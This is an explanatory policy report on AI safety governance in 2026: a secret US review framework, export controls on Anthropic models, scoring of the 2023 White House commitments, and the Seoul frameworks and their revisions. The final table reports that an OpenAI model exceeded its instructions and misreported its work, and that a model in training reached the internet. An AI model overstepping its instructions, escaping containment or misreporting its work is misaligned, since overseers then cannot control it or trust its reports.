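On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went over the finished version with invited companies on 4 August. The official's statement did not mention the classified benchmarks, so the table treats them separately.

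A lawsuit produced better evidence. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request. Allen (2026) explains the request and lawsuit on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A first response in September ran to 132 pages but revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

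On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it found in response to a narrowed request. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

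The index is still the government's own account, but officials produced it for litigation in which a judge could test it, and it gives the framework's title, its length and a date one day before the deadline. The order told agencies to design a framework but not to publish it, so the requirement counts as met. An outsider can't tell whether the framework's seven pages set out a usable procedure for each of the three things developers were supposed to be able to do, or merely restate the order.

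Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either phrase. It reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. While the government reviews a model, the developer must reportedly limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies reportedly take part in the review.

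The government's legal grounds for withholding the document are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. It cited the Act's exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and advice. But in August, the White House official had defended the secrecy by saying the administration need not broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of the document, or the August remark may have been careless. The exemption for internal documents also seems hard to apply to a finished text that officials had reviewed with companies.

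The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who can see it. The latest reports, from early November, are about the refusal to release it. Congress may have more success than the courts in getting the framework released. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

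### Testing and restrictions in 2026

Voluntary government testing predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available before release through CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

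CAISI evaluates models under these agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI and makes its parent agency, NIST, only a consultant on the new scheme. The NSA has the power to decide which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work, including developing the benchmarks.

OpenAI has given the clearest public account of taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". His assessment is weak evidence of the review's quality because he was describing his own company's dealings with a government that can restrict its products. Neither companies nor the government have to disclose the results or who took part,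 so a developer that has said nothing may still have participated. Anthropic and Google commented on the draft framework, but that doesn't show they have submitted models under it.

Two earlier episodes had more visible effects. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but the models went offline for all customers for 19 days.

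Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It criticizes the department for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also questions the legal basis. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but the department has said that merely potential access doesn't count. A control category for model weights would have been a more direct route, but in May 2025 the department rescinded the rule that was to create one.

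On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman calling this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

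Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so they show what the government was willing to do without one, but not whether the framework has made the government's decisions more predictable.

### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A published test would show attackers which capabilities the government fears most, and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer. Companies, too, have reason to want discretion, because a review may expose unreleased products and security arrangements.

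These arguments apply to tests and findings, but much less to procedure. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a consultant who advises the Ethical Tech Project, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret assessment methods, so exporters could work out their obligations without learning how the government tested anything.

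The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability is harder to measure than key length. A public limit on computing power would be easier to apply, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can structure training to stay under it, or make a model more capable afterwards with little extra computing. She therefore treats such a limit as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Publishing even a rough capability threshold might help someone evade it, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many days a review can last or where a developer can appeal.

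The order makes a similar distinction by classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework. Secrecy also makes companies less likely to join a voluntary scheme, because they don't know its terms. Semafor reports industry concern that firms that were not in the August briefings may decline to join for this reason.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions. The public record allows these answers:

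1. *What makes a model covered?* The order says cyber capability, as judged by the NSA's director. Axios' sources add that the model must be closed and state-of-the-art. The threshold is secret, so a developer can ask about its model but can't reliably predict the answer before training it.
2. *How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?* The order allows up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners. It does not say what starts the clock, whether officials can extend it, or what follows. De Mooy wants release to be the default once time runs out. As the scheme is voluntary, a developer should already be free to release its model at any point, but the GPT-5.6 launch suggests that companies may wait for approval.
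3. *Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?* The government and the developer choose together. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order has no selection criteria. De Mooy put the number of organizations with access at roughly 100 in August. Protect Democracy asked for the documents that identify them, and the government released none of the records it found.
4. *What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?* The order provides no appeal and says that it creates no right enforceable in court. The framework might contain an appeal procedure, but outsiders can't check.
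5. *What will the public be told, and when?* Nothing in the order requires a public report. De Mooy asks for yearly statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction. She also repeats a report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but that claim is second-hand.

The order partly answers the first question by naming a type of capability and an official. It does not address appeals or public reporting, so only the framework could cover them. The unpublished pages could answer all five questions satisfactorily, so it is too early to judge the framework's quality, but that possibility does not help a company that has to plan around it.

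### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had made much the same argument on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch.

The order's text does not create a licence. It says developers "would be able to" provide access and sets no penalty for those that don't. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the order could not lawfully have imposed mandatory permits, since it invokes no statute that would allow them.

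But section 3(c) only prevents "this section" from being read as authorizing licensing. It leaves the government's other powers untouched. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and did not rely on section 3, so the administration's actions do not strictly contradict the clause, although the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. This also makes the clause less reassuring, because the government can restrict a model by another route and still comply with the order.

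In a working licensing system, a developer needs permission before release and faces a penalty for releasing without it. The GPT-5.6 launch involved something close to a permission requirement, since OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited for approval. This was two weeks after a competitor's models went offline, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. It is less clear whether there is a penalty. The government acted against Anthropic after release, apparently because of a reported jailbreak, and there is no public evidence that it did so because Anthropic had refused a review.

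The system also has a large gap if it is meant to work as licensing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, so it leaves out leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, but no one has shown that it fits the framework as a whole. The clearest test would be a case in which a developer declined a review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no retaliation. The public might never hear of such a case under the current rules, because the list of covered models is secret and nobody has to disclose who took part in reviews.

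## The 2023 White House company commitments

Nearly three years before Executive Order 14409, the Biden White House obtained public promises from AI companies to test their models, protect them from theft and report on what they can do. The companies signed in three rounds:

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
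- **July 2024:** Apple, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

The eight commitments fill a three-page document. None has a deadline or a stated consequence for failure, and only one specifies what evidence a company must produce.

| Commitment | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming | None, though it applies to every major release | None specified |
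| 2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies | None | None specified |
| 3. Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights | None | None specified |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | None | None specified |
| 5. Develop watermarks or other ways to trace AI-generated audio and images | None | None specified |
| 6. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | None | The reports themselves |
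| 7. Prioritize research on societal risks | None | None specified |
| 8. Help meet society's greatest challenges, and educate students, workers and citizens about AI | None | None specified |

The White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", which gives a start time but no deadline. The fifth commitment is especially open-ended because it covers content from systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermarking system, so a company still working on its watermark today would not have missed a deadline.

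### How Wang and colleagues built the rubric

Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from excerpts of this text, two to seven for each commitment. The excerpts didn't specify how much of an activity was enough, so they wrote a criterion for each indicator. They refined the criteria as disagreements came up during scoring, so they set some thresholds after seeing what companies had published.

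Some criteria are stricter than the commitments' wording. In the fourth commitment, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either action fulfills the promise, but the rubric scores them as separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did one of the two, scored 50%. Under the Toronto coders' rule that two actions joined by "or" count as one commitment, all five would have scored 100%, and the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

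Other criteria are lenient. All 16 companies earned a mark for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Companies also got credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct worked against those steps. For example, Meta earned the mark for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the authors point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

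The authors first collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies as evidence. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and checked the pages it returned. The cut-off was 31 December 2024. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The commitments apply only to models above a certain level of capability, and the authors don't report checking whether each flagship reached it.

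Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Slightly more than half of the final marks were positive, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' 76% is about halfway between that and full agreement.

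A company's total is the number of indicators it satisfied, divided by 30. The paper describes no stage at which companies could see draft scores, correct mistakes or submit more evidence. Every score has a published reason, though, so a company can at least dispute its scores in public afterwards.

### One indicator from wording to score

The first commitment includes internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". To meet the authors' criterion, a company must distinguish its internal red-teaming from external red-teaming, and the internal work must cover at least those three areas. The areas come from the commitment's text, while the authors require the distinction because they chose to score the two kinds of red-teaming separately.

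OpenAI passed because its documentation for o1 describes internal red-teaming in all three areas. Salesforce, Stability AI and Palantir each scored zero here, for different reasons that the totals don't show. Salesforce had disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but the authors found no evidence that they covered the three areas. Stability AI described red-teaming without distinguishing internal from external work. For Palantir, the authors found nothing relevant.

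Seven companies passed, but not all of the published reasons meet the criterion. Amazon passed because it said its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, but the published reason does not mention the three areas. The authors note elsewhere in the scores that Amazon had tested for societal risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The mark may therefore be right, but readers would have to work out the justification themselves.

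The indicators for the seventh commitment, on societal risks, depend even more on interpretation. The commitment's title mentions research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but Adobe got no mark for its fairness research because the authors did not consider it safety research. OpenAI did get that mark, for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing risks. It got no mark for empowering trust and safety teams, even though it had formed a Safety and Security Committee, because the authors found no mention of a team by that name.

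### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 marks (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four marks (13%), but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract on the proceedings website, 54% in the abstract of the published paper and 53% in the results. The marks in the detailed tables add up to 256 out of 480, or 53%.

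| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (abstract) or 23% (tables) |

The headline average score for the security of model weights is 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but the detailed tables give 23% and ten zeros. The figures differ because the tables give full marks to Palantir, a data-analysis company that, to the authors' knowledge, does not develop frontier models. Excluding Palantir gives an average of 18%. That seems the fairest treatment, since a company with no weights to protect has neither kept nor broken this promise.

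Default marks also raise the score for watermarking. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and these companies received full marks. The other eight still averaged about 84%, so watermarking is a strength, but the default marks raise the companies' totals. If inapplicable indicators are dropped instead of counted as successes, the overall average falls from 53% to about 49%, and Inflection's score falls from 37% to 27%.

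The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The July group's extra time is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. The authors suggest that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

Signing early is also hard to separate from being a large frontier developer. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all of them had signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, was a much smaller company and scored below the average for September signatories. Forum membership counted as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, worth about seven percentage points, but members led non-members by 34 points.

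### Undisclosed compliance

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on nearly all of their indicators. The paper argues that it is fair to assess companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had endorsed transparency. Even so, the 17% for model weights is best read as the share of the security indicators for which companies had published enough evidence.

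The authors accept that companies have good reason to keep some security details secret. But they point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

The indicator on insider threats supports their argument. Anthropic earned the mark because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and it is hard to see how disclosing this would help a thief. But such a brief disclosure is poor evidence that the programme works.

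Some of the zeros for security may not even reflect missing disclosure. Meta and Stability AI scored zero, but their flagship models were open, so anyone could download the weights. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it no longer applied to those models after release. The companies would still have needed to protect the weights before release, along with any weights they never released.

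Eight signatories had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but the researchers disagreed with some of what they said. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by releasing documents about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting, and gave marks for information sharing only where a company shared more than it had made public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

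Another option is to ask the companies. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review did so for the commitments' first anniversary, and all of the first seven signatories except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of work on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

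Her findings largely agree with theirs, although public reporting has the second-highest average score in the rubric. That average combines easy and hard indicators. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do, but only five published safety evaluations that met the rubric's requirement to test for severe risks.

### How weights change the ranking

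Because each indicator counts equally, a commitment with more indicators has more influence on the total. Public reporting accounts for 23% of a company's score and reporting by outsiders for 7%. This ratio results from how the text was divided into indicators, since the White House never said that public reporting mattered more than three times as much.

An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose a rubric has six indicators for reporting and two for security.

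| Company | Reporting | Security | Equal weight per indicator | Equal weight per commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50% |
| B | 3 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 5 ÷ 8 = 63% | (50% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 75% |

Company A leads by 12 points under the first method and trails by 25 under the second, although neither company has done anything differently.

The same reversal occurs in the real scores. Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73% when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when every commitment counts equally. Microsoft did better on the security of model weights and on reporting by outsiders, which have few indicators, while Google did better on public reporting, which has the most. OpenAI is first, Anthropic second and Apple last under both methods.

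Neither method accounts for how much harm a failure could cause. A company gets as much credit for describing a model's capabilities as for having a programme to detect insiders who might steal the model. Weighting the scores by severity would address this, but the weights would need defending, and experts would surely disagree about them. All 480 scores are public, so readers can apply their own weights.

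### What the authors recommend

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show a company had met it. The details could go in an appendix if the main text has to stay short. They also want commitments tailored to each company or its role in the supply chain, so that a firm that builds no models isn't asked to protect model weights. A separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, already did some of this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties that reflected the platforms they run.

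Third, they recommend that commitments include a way for the public to check them, such as a report from each company six months after signing. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but note that the page does not prove Anthropic has met them.

The authors particularly want such reports to clarify whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments. Their own scores can't show this, because the standard search query covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. Salesforce's mark for protecting children rests on even older evidence, a 2019 page about the company's role in a task force.

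### The commitments since 2024

The scores describe companies at the end of 2024, and OpenAI's 83% partly reflects its documentation for o1, a model it has since replaced. Ratings of companies' safety frameworks can't be used to update the scores, because those ratings cover different promises. The search scripts and compiled sources are available under a licence that allows reuse, so another team could repeat the exercise with current models.

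Nobody had undone the commitments by October 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, but this doesn't show that companies still follow them or that the Trump administration expects companies to.

The companies also intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. European and state laws now cover some of those issues, so a company could argue that parts of its pledge have lapsed. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so nobody is responsible for deciding whether that argument is right.

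## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories repeated the eight White House promises in similar words. They also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

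### What the companies promised

The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy. It contains eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

- **Managing risk (I–V):** companies assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, and say what they will do if a model reaches one.
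- **Accountability (VI):** they keep to those promises and assign people and resources to the work.
- **Transparency (VII–VIII):** they report publicly on how they carry out the promises, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

A threshold is the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, for example, or by an estimate of risk. They are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

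Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company will continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards can't keep the risk below them.

Each company sets its own threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it must halt only if it judges a risk intolerable. The text encourages companies to consider the findings of independent evaluators and governments, but gives neither a veto. The promise to publish a framework has a deadline and is much easier to check than the promise to halt. The text specifies no penalty for breaking either promise.

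### Who published a framework

The nonprofit METR keeps a list of the frameworks. By the time METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined the first 16. The table, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position in December 2025.

| Status | First 16 signatories | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
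| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a framework. Most of them had been roughly on time. An earlier version of METR's list has 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI but none from Nvidia. It still shows the first edition of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. The 11 companies had therefore published no later than about two months after the Paris summit.

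Not all of the companies' safety policies resulted from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so both had met the commitment to publish before they made it.

The evidence for late 2026 is less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The latest full count is therefore still 12 of 20 companies, though 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax or the Technology Innovation Institute may have published frameworks since. Any new framework would be weaker evidence that the Seoul promise is working, because California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

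IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices. METR does not count this as a framework for managing severe risks, which is consistent with the Seoul text, where companies agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. Models small enough to run on such devices are unlikely to be frontier models, so Samsung's framework probably covers systems that the commitments do not.

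Both companies might answer that they build no frontier models and so have nothing to put in a framework. That would be a good reason to mark the halting promise "not applicable", as with Palantir on the security of model weights, but a weaker excuse for missing the publication deadline, since either company could have published a page explaining why it had set no thresholds. Counting both documents as frameworks would raise the total to 14 of 20 (70%), and leaving both companies out would make it 12 of 18 (67%).

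### What the frameworks contain

A company may publish a framework that lacks something it promised in Seoul. METR looked for nine common elements in the 12 frameworks and quoted the passages that contain them. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

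The Seoul commitments call for all three of those last elements. By METR's count, only six companies have frameworks that include all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They make up half of the companies with published frameworks and 30% of the signatories.

Even this count is generous, because METR records whether a framework addresses a subject, and some of the passages commit the company to very little. METR credits Nvidia with a condition for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft's equivalent passage is much firmer, saying the company will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. METR's comparison also omits parts of the Seoul text, such as the duty to explain how a company chose its thresholds.

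The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, compared the companies' frameworks with the Seoul commitments. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" in February 2025, with a grade for each company based on the quality of its policy and, where there was evidence, its actions. The group reported in a press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, that most signatories had not met every component of the commitments. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, including biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. The grades are one group's opinion, and these first results predate several revised frameworks.

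Some of the frameworks from that month had conditions that the Seoul text doesn't contain. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Conditions like these make it hard to say that a company has broken its promise.

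*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the same 12 companies' frameworks and similarly finds the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has complied. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use in the industry would score 54%, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. Immature science therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since competitors have already adopted better practices.

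### Do companies follow them?

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies completed. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the July 2026 results.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Safety frameworks | Overall |
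|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

These grades don't measure whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. The index leaves out 13 of the 20 signatories and covers subjects outside the commitments, such as current harms and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− for safety frameworks, although neither had published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

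The results for xAI show how two trackers can disagree without either making a mistake. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment because xAI's framework sets numerical limits, such as requiring that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The institute's reviewers checked what happens when a model exceeds a limit. They found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

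Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The low grades partly reflect how much safety these reviewers think the technology needs. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. This may be true of some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no framework, since the Seoul commitment makes no exception for open models.

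No tracker has systematically compared companies' decisions with the rules in their own frameworks. To do this, outsiders would need internal test results and records of who decided what, and companies rarely publish either.

### When a company rewrites its own standard

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison allow for updates. Anthropic's updates have been the most visible. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy by November 2026, five of them published from February 2026 onwards, starting with version 3.0.

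Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training when a model became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, if that protection was not yet in place. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company could let less careful competitors take the lead and leave the world no safer. Google DeepMind had already argued in its framework that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one company adopts them. This is a serious argument, especially for a company that believes it is more careful than its competitors. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in September 2023, when it published its first policy, so a good explanation of the change would have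 to include what had happened since.

The institute's reviewers called such changes "moving goalposts" and urged Anthropic to reverse this one. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. That is his interpretation, and a policy that no longer guarantees a pause isn't a plan to release unsafe models. The critics are still more convincing about what the pledge is worth as a commitment, because companies are most tempted to cut corners when competitors are close, which is when the new condition would free Anthropic from having to pause.

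The Seoul text lets companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they publish the changes and their reasons. It is less clear whether a company can drop the promise to halt, which is itself in paragraph IV, and nobody has the authority to settle the question. On a narrow reading, a company may change its tests and thresholds but must still halt when it can't keep the risk below those thresholds. On a broad reading, a company may change anything in the eight paragraphs if it explains why, and only the three general outcomes are fixed. The narrow reading is more plausible, because there would be little reason to limit the promise with the words "in the extreme" if any signatory could cancel it by publishing an explanation.

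When a company changes a pledge in its framework, a tracker should keep the old pledge as a separate entry, marked "withdrawn" with the date, and add the new wording beside it with a note on whether it is stronger or weaker. Scoring only the current version would reward a company for deleting difficult pledges, and scoring only the original would penalize improvements. The tracker should code the old pledge as "broken" only if the company acted against it while it was in force. It should also record whether the company published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires, and judge each company decision by the version in force when it was made.

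A tracker needs a separate entry for the Seoul promise because a company can't amend it alone. The promise has no exception for when a competitor is close behind, so if Anthropic continued past a threshold of intolerable risk for that reason, it might comply with its own policy but still break the promise, at least on the narrow reading.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework, as its models approached or reached the most serious thresholds in it. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule when it first applies, because it then learns whether the rule works. But the company also has the most to gain from weakening the rule at that point, so a tracker should preserve the wording from just before the revision.

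### OpenAI and the halting promise in 2026

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Under the second version, as METR quotes it, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

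Several decisions in the second half of 2026 bear on this rule.

| Date | Decision | OpenAI's stated reason | Tied to a capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Yes |
| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | A security incident and Astra's capabilities | Partly |
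| Until 28 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | It wanted better safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | Partly |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical, with plans to release it but limit its advanced cyber abilities | Safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk | Yes |
| September, until 1 October | Paused training of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | No |
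| Reported 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | No |

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, and it named the threshold and the measures it was taking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

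It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. The company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after July's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, and had started to implement them. If it was still deciding what a Critical standard should contain when it first suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, a strict reading of the framework would have required a complete halt. OpenAI could answer that the rule required it only to specify the safeguards, and that it did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September. The published accounts don't include the date the standard was completed, so the right status is "in progress" for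 August and "not verifiable" for the halt.

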